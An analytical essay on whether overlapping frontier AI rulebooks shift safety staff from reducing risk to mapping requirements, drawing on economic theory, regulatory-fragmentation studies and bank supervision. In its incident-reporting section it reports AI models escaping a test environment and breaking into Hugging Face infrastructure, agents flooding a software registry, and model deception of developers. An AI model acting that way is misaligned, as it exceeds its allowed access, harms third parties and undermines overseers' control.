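# Do Overlapping AI Rulebooks Shift Safety Effort from Reducing Risk to Mapping Requirements?

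## What overlapping AI rules ask for, and how they could help or hinder safety work

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, codes and company commitments that govern the development of the most capable general-purpose AI models. It applies mainly to frontier developers, the few companies (including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) that train these models. It mainly addresses severe harms: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Most of it is recent. Companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023, the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California passed a law in 2025, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

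These rulebooks, meaning the sets of requirements that a developer must meet or has promised to meet, overlap a good deal. People disagree about whether the overlap is good for safety. Some think it makes scarce safety staff spend their time matching documents to clauses. Others think the rules are converging on a minimum practice that companies follow everywhere, which makes safety work harder to skip. In this debate, it is easy to confuse the cost of complying, changes in what companies write, and changes in actual risk. A law can be expensive and lengthen every safety document in the industry without making any model less dangerous, and a law that costs little to comply with can prevent a disaster.

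### The rulebooks in December 2026

The table draws on two sources. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a summary of the binding laws, last updated in July 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, also covers the voluntary commitments and the federal measures. Two of the laws, including California's, define what they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The other two state laws copy California's definition.

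| Rulebook | Whom it binds | In force | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers with models above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market; the EU's AI Office can exempt or add models | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | August 2025 | Voluntary; a recognised way to show compliance with the Act |
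| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | Binding |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 1 January 2027 | Binding from that date |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later | Binding from those dates |
| The developer's own safety framework | The company that publishes it | Varies; the earliest date from September 2023 | Voluntary in origin, enforceable under the state laws |
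| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 20 companies | May 2024 | Voluntary |
| US federal testing before release | Companies that agree to it | Executive order of June 2026; some testing agreements are older | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that seek certification | December 2023 | Voluntary standard |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Organisations that adopt it | January 2023 | Voluntary guidance |

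The last column simplifies how binding safety frameworks and the Code of Practice are. A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These frameworks began as unenforceable promises. California now requires large developers to have one and can fine a developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow it, so the company's own text has become part of its legal obligations. Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that declines, as Meta did, must still comply with the AI Act and show by other adequate means that it does.

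### Mapping one requirement

All four laws and the Code have a rule on reporting incidents, but the deadlines and required contents differ. Suppose that intruders copy the weights of a frontier model (its trained numerical parameters), and that someone later dies in an attack that the stolen model made possible. According to METR's summary, California gives the developer 15 days from discovery to inform the state's Office of Emergency Services, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code allows five days for the theft of the weights and ten for a death. California requires only a short, plain description, whereas the Code calls for a root cause analysis and an account of corrective measures, with interim reports at least every four weeks until the company has resolved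 the incident.

A compliance officer can deal with all of this through one internal procedure with an on-call team, a decision within 24 hours, and a report template that covers what the most demanding authority requires. Mapping means showing, rulebook by rulebook, that this procedure satisfies the relevant clause, without changing the procedure. While mapping, however, the officer might discover that the company cannot detect when someone copies its model weights, and engineers might then build a way to do so. Building it is substantive safety work, meaning work that lowers the chance or size of harm or finds out how large it is. Mapping can therefore lead to safety work without being safety work itself, and much of the disagreement over overlapping rules is about how often it does.

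The usual tool is a crosswalk, a table that matches the clauses of one rulebook to those of another. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) builds a recent one from three very different documents. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and outside bodies can certify compliance with it. The NIST framework, from the US standards agency, is voluntary advice grouped under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The EU AI Act is law. The crosswalk sorts their contents into eight domains. The domain for monitoring after release matches Articles 72 and 73 of the Act with NIST's Manage function and the ISO clauses on performance evaluation and improvement. A company can therefore use one good set of monitoring records for all three.

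This shows that the three documents cover the same activity, but Dhiman emphasises that a company which satisfies one does not necessarily satisfy the others. An ISO certificate shows that an organisation runs a conforming management system. The Act sets requirements for particular AI systems, and Dhiman calls using the certificate as proof of meeting them "a category error with liability consequences". This will change only when the EU adopts harmonised standards, which are technical standards that carry a legal presumption of conformity.

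The monitoring row could also mislead a frontier developer. Articles 72 and 73 concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that score credit applications, and the European Commission has drafted separate incident guidance and a template for Article 73. The duty to report incidents involving frontier models comes from Article 55. Dhiman's table covers general-purpose models only in general terms and in a different row, so a developer that read across the monitoring row would find the wrong article.

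Even a correct match of clauses leaves open whether a given event falls under them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* examines whether OpenAI had to report this. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to property. This seems to mean physical property, in which case OpenAI had nothing to report. But the Commission's guidelines stretch the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, which would make the incident reportable. In California, three of the four categories of reportable incident require physical harm to have occurred already, and the fourth, a model's deception of its developer, requires a judgement that catastrophic risk has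 materially increased. A crosswalk would correctly match the two laws under "incident reporting", but it would not settle whom OpenAI had to notify. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office.

Crosswalks can substantially reduce paperwork. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) applies one to AI in road traffic systems, using the same three documents as Dhiman. It reduces 154 obligations to 12 controls (internal practices that each answer one or more requirements), and 37 separate compliance documents to 20, a cut of 45.9%. In a simpler deployment, a rural intersection with two AI components, the cut is only 25%. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal are unusually careful to distinguish three levels of evidence: that the table is consistent with itself, that it behaves sensibly when the deployment changes, and that practitioners and auditors find it works. They tested the first two, on four scenarios that they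 wrote themselves and no operator reviewed. The 45.9% figure counts only documents, and nobody has measured the hours saved or any effect on accidents.

### How overlap could crowd out safety work

Crowding out is the loss of substantive safety work because its staff, money or attention go to compliance. Most obviously, researchers have less time to test models when they have to fill in templates. This would matter little if companies could weigh the two uses of researchers' time correctly, but there is a well-known economic argument that they will not.

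*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a principal, such as an employer, who wants an agent to do several things but can reward only what it can measure. Its example is the proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test does not capture. In the formal model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, the principal sees a noisy signal of each, and pay rises with the signals. The key assumption is that the agent's burden depends only on total effort, so an hour of work is equally tiresome on any task.

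With two tasks, write t₁ for effort on documentation and t₂ for effort on safety research. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the expected signals that these efforts produce, and α₁ and α₂ the rewards attached to them. Leaving out the terms for risk and fixed pay, which do not affect the choice of effort, the agent maximises

α₁μ₁(t₁) + α₂μ₂(t₂) − C(t₁ + t₂).

Where some of each task gets done, the best choice satisfies

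α₁μ₁′(t₁) = α₂μ₂′(t₂) = C′(t₁ + t₂),

which says that the last hour on each task brings the same reward, and that this reward just covers the cost of the hour. Now let a new law raise α₁, the penalty for missing documentation. Effort on documentation goes up. Total effort goes up as well, which makes every further hour more costly, and so effort on research has to come down until its last hour is worth the higher cost. With diminishing returns to research, the fall in research is smaller than the rise in documentation. A company in this position could announce, truthfully, that it is devoting more effort to safety than ever before, while its safety research shrinks.

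Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder an activity is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any other activity that competes with it for attention. In some cases a flat wage is best. Applied to regulation, this means heavy fines for missing paperwork are safest where the authority can also observe the testing and the safeguards. Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A company does roughly that when it hires compliance staff and keeps its researchers out of compliance work.

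The multitask model has a single principal, and a frontier developer has several. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, study what happens when several principals try to influence the same agent independently, and one of their examples is a firm that answers to different levels of government. Suppose there are J principals. Let π be the probabilities of the various outcomes, which depend on what the agent does, q the combined value of each outcome to the principals, and y the combined payments they offer the agent. If the principals cooperated, they would choose π and y to maximise π·(q − y), the expected value less the expected payments. When each acts alone, the result (π₀, y₀) has to satisfy a different condition: it must maximise

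π·(q + (J − 1)y₀ − Jy).

With one principal, J is 1 and the two expressions are equal. With more than one, they can differ, and Bernheim and Whinston show when. Uncoordinated principals can get the ideal action at the ideal cost if cooperating principals could. But when even cooperating principals would fall short because they cannot see what the agent does, acting separately generally makes the outcome even worse. AI safety is a case of the second kind, since no authority can directly observe how carefully a developer works.

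The inefficiency in this result is in the agent's choice of action, so the result does not quite prove that many regulators mean wasted effort. Another of their theorems is that whatever action the agent ends up taking, the principals jointly induce it at the lowest possible cost. This is because each principal in the model can undo what the others have offered by subtracting it from its own offer. That works with money, but New York cannot give back the hours that a developer has spent on a report for California. Common agency therefore supports the worry that separate authorities will steer a developer towards the wrong mix of work, but the worry about duplicated documents needs its own evidence.

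Research on workplace safety comes closer to that. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes safety work, the activities an organisation carries out to manage safety, from the safety of work, the prevention of injury. Organisations cannot easily show that a given measure prevented an injury, so they offer evidence of their activities instead, and this comes to stand in for evidence of the outcome. Mapping requirements is a very clear example of demonstrated activity. But the distinction does not exactly match the one between mapping and substantive safety work. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is also safety work in Rae and Provan's sense, and whether it protects anyone is an empirical question.

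*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals focused on administrative, demonstrated and social activities, found physical safety work hard to do within their organisation, and often could not say what a given task was meant to achieve. *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), from AIHS, Australia's professional body for workplace safety, describes research showing that new requirements in the construction industry were easy to add, particularly after an accident or under outside pressure, and difficult to remove. Companies responded to serious events with blanket rules that reached well beyond the original hazard. If AI rules accumulate in the same way, the burden in 2026 is a poor guide to the burden in 2030.

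Construction sites differ from AI laboratories in many ways, and Rae and Provan give another reason for caution. They argue that safety work may be necessary even if it prevents no injuries, because an organisation that could not persuade outsiders it was doing enough would not be allowed to operate. This is almost literally true for a frontier developer, which must show compliance to sell in Europe. An hour spent mapping requirements can therefore be worthwhile for market access, even if it makes no model safer.

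### How overlap could strengthen it

The case for convergence rests on how similar the rules are. CSIS compared six state bills, the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic, and found four obligations in all nine texts. The developer must adopt a safety framework, publish at least a summary of it, assess its models for dangerous capabilities, and take measures against the dangers it finds. The texts differ mainly in which models, risks and incidents they cover. If the core obligations are the same everywhere, a company can meet them once through a common control set, a single internal list of practices built to satisfy several rulebooks. Butt and colleagues found that 80% of the documents in their larger scenarios served all three rulebooks.

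The remaining differences may also help safety, because following the strictest rule everywhere is often simpler than running a separate process for each jurisdiction. (The spread of European rules in this way is called the Brussels effect, though CSIS attributes most of the convergence in frontier AI to the same experts, companies and civil society groups taking part in every negotiation.) A developer that can file an incident report within 72 hours for New York can easily meet California's 15-day deadline. But this works only where meeting the strict rule also meets the looser one, as it does with deadlines. It works only partly for definitions of an incident, and not at all for recipients, since a developer that reports to New York's authorities must still report to California's. Some separate requirements will therefore remain however much the rules converge.

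Overlapping rules could also affect the balance of power inside a company, which seems to me the most interesting part of the argument and the hardest to observe.

Suppose a safety lead wants two more weeks of testing before a release and the product team does not. Outside rules give the safety lead more to appeal to than the company's good intentions. The lead can point out that the company committed to the tests in its published framework, that California can fine it for not following that framework, and that employees who report a breach have legal protection. The EU's Code goes further. According to METR's summary, signatories must give the people responsible for severe risks appropriate staff, money and computing power, and outside evaluators should have adequate time with a model before release, with a recommended minimum of twenty business days.

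How much leverage this gives is uncertain. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, and less for a larger one, so embarrassment probably matters more than the money. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 check whether a developer followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. CSIS adds that the shared obligations amount to a lowest common denominator, and that the ambitious bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. A law that requires what careful companies already do will change little at those companies, but it may change more at others. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

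### An invented example

Some made-up numbers help show when each effect would dominate. Suppose a developer faces four rulebooks with 50 requirements each, and 35 are the same in all four. Each rulebook then has 15 of its own, so the four contain 200 clauses but only 35 + 4 × 15 = 95 distinct requirements. Suppose also that producing the evidence for one requirement takes 0.1 person-years.

A company that treats each rulebook separately spends 200 × 0.1 = 20 person-years. A company with a common control set spends 11.5 person-years, of which 95 × 0.1 = 9.5 go to the controls and 200 × 0.01 = 2 go to mapping every clause at 0.01 person-years each. The table shows what is left for substantive safety work in a year. The rows on hiring also use an invented assumption that researchers still do a tenth of the compliance work, because only they can explain their tests. "Break-even" is the increase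 in risk reduction per remaining research year needed to make up for the loss.

| | Separate compliance | Common control set |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance work | 20 person-years | 11.5 person-years |
| Safety staff of 100, researchers diverted | 80 left; break-even 25% | 88.5 left; break-even 13% |
| Safety staff of 10, researchers diverted | None left, and 10 too few | None left, and 1.5 too few |
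| Safety staff of 100, compliance staff hired | 98 left; break-even 2% | 98.85 left; break-even 1.2% |
| Safety staff of 10, compliance staff hired | 8 left; break-even 25% | 8.85 left; break-even 13% |

The size of the safety staff matters more here than the amount of overlap. For the team of 100, a common control set reduces the loss of research from serious to moderate. The team of 10 cannot comply without hiring, however well it maps the requirements, and even after hiring it loses as large a share of its research as the big team does when it diverts its own people. If the new salaries come out of a fixed safety budget, the company also loses research because it employs fewer researchers than it otherwise would.

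The break-even figures assume that every research year is equally valuable. If a company drops its least promising projects first, the loss is smaller. If risk reduction is proportional to the square root of research staff, the large team's break-even falls from 25% to about 12% under separate compliance, and from 13% to about 6% with a common control set. The gain could also come from new safety practices rather than better research. The rules could offset 11.5 lost person-years by leading the company to adopt ten new practices, such as security measures or outside evaluations, each worth 1.15 person-years of research. That is plausible if the company was previously skipping something important, but a company already doing everything the rules require would have no gain to offset the lost research time.

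In the same example, convergence also reduces the work of complying with another rulebook. A fifth one, with the same 35 shared requirements and 15 new ones, would take 5 person-years if handled separately. Adding it to the common control set would take 2 person-years, 1.5 for the new requirements and 0.5 for mapping. The common set saves more work than it adds once the four original rulebooks share seven requirements.

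### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would be records of staff time, from before and after a rulebook took effect, that separate mapping requirements from testing, safeguards and security. Interviews or observation like those Provan and colleagues carried out could be used instead. A combined total for "safety and compliance" would not help, because in the multitask model that total rises while research falls.

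Hiring is easier to observe from outside but harder to interpret. A surge in advertisements for compliance staff could mean that companies are moving money away from research, but it could equally well mean that they are hiring specialists to spare researchers the compliance work. It would help to know whether the number of researchers fell, or grew more slowly than at similar companies without the new obligations. The laws allow a few such comparisons, between developers above and below California's revenue threshold, or between Meta, which did not sign the EU's Code, and the companies that did. But there are so few frontier developers that one company's peculiarities could outweigh any effect of the rules.

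Changes in practice are better evidence for the common floor than changes in documents, because a company can write a longer safety framework without changing what it does. A new test, a delayed release, or a safeguard extended to customers outside the jurisdiction that required it shows that the rules affected the work itself, provided that the change was not already under way.

Rates of harm or failure matter most, but they are the hardest measures to use. Catastrophes are too rare to give a usable rate. Reported incidents are more numerous, but a new reporting duty will raise their number even if nothing has become more dangerous, and companies differ in what they report. According to LawAI, OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach but not about an earlier incident, in May 2026, in which its agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages. Failure rates in tests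 that stay the same from year to year, such as the share of attempted attacks that get past a model's safeguards, would be more informative, as long as the developer does not train its models to pass those tests.

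## US companies that answer to many federal agencies

The first systematic evidence on how overlapping regulators affect companies comes from ordinary listed companies in the United States. *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) examines companies when several federal agencies oversee a single issue. Climate disclosure, for example, concerns both the Environmental Protection Agency and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The paper found that companies facing more fragmentation had higher costs, lower productivity and profits, and slower growth, even though companies could in principle gain from overlap by lobbying whichever agency is easiest to influence or by following the laxest rule.

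### How the index works

The US government publishes its rules, proposed rules and notices in a daily journal, the Federal Register. Kalmenovitz and colleagues sorted the full text from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, using a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together. For instance, the topic in which "habitat" and "population" are prominent is endangered species.

Each document names the agency that wrote it, so the authors could calculate every agency's share of the words on a topic in a given year. If ωₐ is the share of agency a, the fragmentation of the topic is

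1 − Σ ωₐ².

The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists normally apply to firms' market shares to measure market concentration. If the SEC writes 100 words on a topic and the Federal Reserve writes 1,900, their shares are 5% and 95%, and fragmentation is 1 − (0.0025 + 0.9025) = 0.095. If they wrote equal amounts, it would be 0.5. In the actual data, nuclear materials score 0.39, and freedom of information, which almost every agency deals with, scores 0.95.

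The paper then applies the same topic model to each company's annual report to estimate how much each topic matters to that company, and uses those weights to average the topic scores. A company that devoted 60% of its report to a topic with a score of 0.4, and 40% to one with a score of 0.9, would score 0.6. Real companies' scores span a much narrower range than 0.4 to 0.9. The hospital operator HCA, at 0.73, and the bank Wells Fargo, at 0.87, are close to the two extremes.

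The index measures how many agencies write about a company's concerns, but two agencies can write about a topic without both imposing duties on the company. One check compared the index with the number of agencies that mention large companies by name in the Federal Register, and companies with higher scores were mentioned by more agencies. A second check, based on the agencies that companies name in their annual reports, gave a significant result only in the financial industry.

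### What fragmentation costs

The sample has 60,573 annual observations of companies between 1995 and 2019. The regressions compare each company with itself in other years, and the stricter versions also compare it with others in the same industry and year. The table shows what followed a one-standard-deviation rise in fragmentation, about 0.027 on the index, or a fifth of the gap between HCA and Wells Fargo. The effect sizes are from the 2022 working paper by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, some converted to simpler units.

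| Outcome in the following year | Change after a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Overhead costs, relative to assets | Up 3.8% of a standard deviation, or about 1 percentage point |
| Productivity (output for given labour and capital) | Down 3.2% of a standard deviation |
| Return on assets | Down 4.7–5.0% of a standard deviation, or about 1 percentage point |
| Sales growth | Down about 4.2 percentage points |
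| Asset growth | Down about 5.7 percentage points |
| Employees, relative to assets | Up about 2%, in the stricter version only |
| Newly listed competitors | 0.67 fewer |
| Competitors leaving the company's market | Up 8.6% |
| Competitors in total | 6.1 fewer |

Most of these effects are modest, but the growth figures are surprisingly large, given that sales in the sample grew by about 11% a year on average. In the raw data, sales grew by 12.9% a year in the least fragmented fifth of observations and by 9.5% in the most fragmented fifth, a gap of just over 3 points across roughly three standard deviations of fragmentation. The regression implies a much steeper relationship. That can happen when a regression compares each company with itself over time, but the exact size of the growth effect deserves some caution.

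The hiring result is the most relevant to frontier developers. Kalmenovitz and colleagues think that companies hire more people to meet the additional requirements, which fits the rise in overhead. But the data cover only total employment, so they cannot show whether this hiring protects other work or displaces it. The rise in overhead is ambiguous in the same way, as the multitask model suggests.

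The figures on competitors come from a database that groups companies by how they describe their products and lists 26 competitors for the typical company. Companies that left a market were still publicly traded, so they had changed business rather than gone bankrupt. The published version of the study also reports that small firms in particular become more likely to exit. One would expect this if dealing with another agency costs a small company nearly as much as a large one.

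### Redundant and inconsistent demands

Overlapping rules can be costly because they are redundant or inconsistent. Suppose two agencies both require a company to track its pollution. Their demands are redundant if they require the same figures on two different forms, and inconsistent if one requires metric units and the other imperial. In more complicated cases, the company may not know how to reconcile the two demands.

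To separate the effects of contradictory rules from those of redundant ones, Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked at who wrote the documents in the Federal Register, nearly 80% of which have a single agency as author. They assumed that when agencies write a document together, they remove the contradictions, and that any remaining burden comes from redundancy. They then identified companies whose annual reports deal mainly with topics that agencies write about jointly, and tested whether fragmentation hurt those companies less.

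The effect was smaller for these companies on four of the six outcomes. It was about a fifth smaller for overhead, a third smaller for asset growth and almost half as large for profitability, and it nearly disappeared for hiring. The effects on productivity and sales growth did not differ significantly. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that both redundancy and inconsistency are costly, and that inconsistency matters more.

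This conclusion is plausible, but the test supports it less firmly than the paper suggests. Most of the effect on overhead remains even where agencies coordinate. Two agencies that write a rule together may also well ask for one form instead of two, so some of the benefit that the paper credits to consistency could come from less duplication.

If they are right, mapping will help less than the number of matching clauses suggests. A crosswalk works well for redundant demands. When two demands conflict, it can reveal the conflict, but the company still has to run two processes or ask the regulators what to do. Many differences between AI rules, such as different reporting deadlines, are milder because a company can satisfy both rules by meeting the stricter one. The authorship test cannot distinguish these differences from contradictions, so it does not show how burdensome each kind is.

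Crosswalks also miss much of what regulators do. Final rules make up 32% of the words in the Federal Register, while notices, which include hearings, approvals and enforcement actions, make up 44%. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found a strong link between fragmentation and productivity when they measured fragmentation from notices alone, but no link when they used final rules alone. A company that had matched every rule would still have to deal with each agency's day-to-day activity.

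Agencies could remedy this by writing rules jointly, but they may have little reason to. In a summary of their published study, Kalmenovitz and colleagues report that agency staff are more likely to be promoted when their agency expands into topics outside its core expertise. Some fragmentation may therefore arise because it helps regulators' careers, whether or not the extra oversight is useful.

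### Is fragmentation the cause?

Companies with many regulators might do badly for other reasons, which the study tried to rule out. It controlled for the amount of regulation on each company's topics, so that the results would reflect how agencies divide up regulation rather than how much of it there is. It also controlled for the range of topics a company deals with, its size and its investment opportunities. The main results held when the study used anywhere from 57 to 1,000 topics, and when it repeatedly dropped a random 1% of the sample.

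A company that restructures or enters a new business could acquire new regulators and new costs at the same time. The study therefore excluded companies that had changed industry, changed their number of business segments, or grown or shrunk by more than 20%. The results remained significant, though the last exclusion cut the effect on sales growth by over 40%. Some reduction is natural, because that exclusion removes the companies whose growth varies most.

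The published version adds two more tests. One matches companies' topics with Federal Register topics at random, 1,000 times, to check that the results did not arise by chance. The other assesses how stable the estimates would be if the regressions had left out important variables.

These tests make coincidence unlikely, but they cannot exclude every hidden cause. For example, a dangerous product might attract several agencies and also lose customers. Comparing companies within an industry does not solve this problem if only some of them make the product. The researchers looked for sudden changes in fragmentation to use as a natural experiment, but found none that were large enough and affected enough companies. They also had no equivalent of the fixed rotation between state and federal bank examiners, which allows bank studies to observe two regulators at the same bank.

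Hasan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, came closer to such an experiment. They found that a rise in fragmentation of one standard deviation makes a company about 21.7% less likely to become a takeover target. One reason seems to be uncertainty, since companies with more fragmented oversight have more volatile share prices and profits, and analysts disagree more about their future earnings. Another seems to be cost, because these companies also have higher overhead, as in the earlier study. The stock market reacts more favourably to purchases of such companies than to other deals, which Hasan and colleagues take to mean that only buyers with strong reasons persist.

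Kalmenovitz and colleagues use the 2016 election of Donald Trump as a natural experiment, since fragmentation fell sharply afterward. Companies whose regulation had been highly fragmented before 2017 then became more likely takeover targets, relative to their peers. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation over the whole period, but the new administration was also cutting regulation in general. Kalmenovitz and colleagues show that the total volume of text in the Federal Register dropped from 2017, and that some environmental topics became more fragmented while banking became less so. The rise in takeovers could partly reflect lighter rules rather than fewer regulators.

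### Counting duplicates in EU law

Counting duplicated requirements in the laws themselves is a more direct way to measure overlap. Bocconi University cites a BusinessEurope analysis that found 169 duplicated requirements in 13 EU laws bearing on permits for industrial projects. The duplicated requirements differed in 29% of cases and were outright inconsistent in 11%, or about 19 requirements. If these categories do not overlap, about 60% of the duplicates were simple repetition, which a crosswalk could handle.

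BusinessEurope, which produced the count, is a lobby group for companies. Its members would benefit from simpler rules, so it had a reason to count generously. The figure of 169 also means little without the total number of requirements in the 13 laws, and it weights every duplicate equally, regardless of how long compliance takes.

The group's individual examples are more persuasive. BusinessEurope's *Simplification of the Digital Rulebook* (2025) describes an intruder breaking into an energy company and compromising its data. The company has to report the incident under both the EU's law on the resilience of critical services and its cybersecurity law, which make inconsistent demands. A frontier developer whose model weights were stolen would be in a similar position.

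Other analysts, looking at other laws, have found much less duplication. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, assessed three EU laws on corporate sustainability for the European Parliament and found no explicit overlap in what they require companies to report. The European Commission had proposed simplifying these laws, apparently to remove such overlaps. Such results depend heavily on whether the analyst counts two rules as duplicates when they cover the same subject, or only when they require the same information.

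### Costs to companies and harm to the public

This research measures profits, growth, takeovers and numbers of clauses, not whether regulation prevented harms such as injuries, chemical spills or stolen data. It can therefore show that overlapping regulation burdens companies, but not that it makes anyone less safe. Kalmenovitz and colleagues say that their findings are not conclusive about whether federal regulation works, and that duplicating a requirement can give added assurance that a company meets it. Slower growth, which they count as a drawback, might even be welcome to someone who thinks that AI companies are moving too fast.

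Some of the evidence even hints at benefits. Companies with more fragmented oversight spend less on lobbying, probably because it is harder to know which agency to target. That could make it harder for an industry to capture its regulators. *Spillovers from Regulatory Fragmentation* (2024) reports that such companies also pay higher effective tax rates, which suggests that oversight by other agencies restrains their tax planning. However, the tax authority scrutinizes these companies less. It may be relying on the other regulators, which is a risk if each agency assumes that another is checking.

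Low fragmentation does not guarantee good oversight. Aviation safety inspection is among the least fragmented topics in the Federal Register, but it is also among the topics whose volume of text fell most over the period. Kalmenovitz and colleagues mention this fall as a cause for concern in light of the Boeing disaster.

In this literature, the claim that overlap displaces useful work appears as an opinion. Freshfields' *Streamlining the EU Digital Rulebook*, which the technology industry group DOT Europe commissioned, says that administrative burden often leaves digital businesses with less capacity for the requirements that actually benefit customers. Lawyers who advise these businesses are well placed to notice this, but the report gives no figures for it. Researchers could test the claim better with existing data. Kalmenovitz and colleagues have published their index for companies that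 file reports with the SEC, from 1995 onwards, and it could be compared with workplace injuries, product recalls or toxic releases at the same companies.

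## Banks examined in turn by state and federal supervisors

State and federal examiners take turns examining thousands of American banks and grade them on the same scale. Those grades help show whether a second supervisor makes oversight more rigorous or only adds paperwork.

### Charters and ratings

A US bank needs a charter, or licence to operate, and the charter determines who supervises it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is the main supervisor of banks with a national charter. A bank with a state charter has two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve (the Fed) if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Until 2011, a separate federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), supervised thrifts (savings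 banks that specialise in home loans).

Examiners visit the bank, review its loans and meet its managers. They then give it a CAMELS rating, from 1 (best) to 5, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A 1 or 2 means few concerns. A worse rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premium and block it from merging or opening branches.

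State-chartered banks used to face state and federal examinations in the same year. To reduce this burden, the Riegle Act of 1994 let federal agencies accept a state's examination in place of their own. The two supervisors then took turns examining each bank, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18 months.

### Same bank, different grade

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the supervisors. Because the schedule is fixed in advance, federal examiners are no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank is in trouble. The figures here come from the 2013 manuscript of the study, which covers 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. In essence, it estimates

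rating = bank's average + quarter's average + β × federal + noise,

where "federal" is 1 for a federal examination and 0 for a state one. Agarwal and colleagues found a β of 0.095, so federal examiners gave worse grades. That looks tiny on a five-point scale, but ratings seldom change, and it is about a third of the normal variation in a single bank's rating over time. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a 3 or worse. The gap was widest for management, the component that leaves most to the examiner's judgement.

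State examiners made 55% of the upgrades. For banks that began with a federal examination, the average rating worsened by 0.07 at that examination and recovered by 0.05 at the next one, by state examiners. Some of this recovery may be deserved, since a bank that fixes what federal examiners criticised will be in better shape when state examiners arrive.

The table shows how banks' accounts changed with the supervisor. Its last column covers the 1990s move from joint to alternating supervision, which the study examines separately.

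| | Average, 1996–2010 | Under federal rather than state supervision | After the move from joint to alternating supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (higher is worse) | 1.70 | Up 0.095 | Down 0.081 |
| Capital, relative to assets | 10.4% | Up 0.05 points, weakly significant | No significant change |
| Running costs, relative to revenue | 67.1% | Up 0.32 points | Down, probably by 1.8 points |
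| Return on assets | 0.96% | Down 0.017 points | No significant change |
| Non-performing loans, relative to all loans | 1.16% | Up 0.04 points | Down 0.15 points |
| Loan growth | 3.0% | No significant change | No significant change |

Agarwal and colleagues think that federal examiners made banks admit to bad loans and correct other problems. The rise in non-performing loans is mainly a change in what banks report. Capital is a closer measure of actual risk because it absorbs losses, but the effect on capital is small and statistically the weakest. Banks also began adjusting their costs, profits and bad loans in the two quarters before federal examiners were due. They call this window-dressing, although a bank that admits to bad loans early because it expects a strict examiner is doing roughly what supervision is meant to make it do.

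### What the end of joint examinations did

The move to alternating examinations is the more direct test of what happens when a government removes a duplicate examination. Agarwal and colleagues compared state-chartered banks with similar national banks and thrifts, whose supervision had not changed, for eight quarters before and after the move. Costs fell at the state-chartered banks, so the old arrangement had been a burden. (The manuscript gives the fall as 0.018 without a unit, which probably means 1.8 percentage points.) But these banks also received more favourable ratings and reported fewer bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to softer supervision, since the stricter federal examiners now came half as often.

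This reading assumes that the stricter supervisor prevailed when both were present. It also leaves open whether state examiners contributed anything to joint supervision, because the banks lost the rigour of federal supervision.

The saving may not have come entirely from reduced paperwork. In the rotation data, where a bank faces only one examination at a time, running costs also rise under federal supervision, and salaries are the largest part of that rise. The accounts do not separate extra staff time spent fixing loans from time spent preparing files. The overhead figures for companies that answer to many agencies have the same ambiguity.

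### Were the strict examiners right?

In a letter about an earlier draft of the study, CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, objected that a harsher rating is not necessarily a correct one. It argued that state examiners understand local conditions, and that the "productive tension" between state and federal supervisors protects against both lax and overzealous supervision. It also objected that the study treated the examinations as independent when the agencies coordinate closely. This coordination may strengthen the finding, because supervisors who confer should agree more often.

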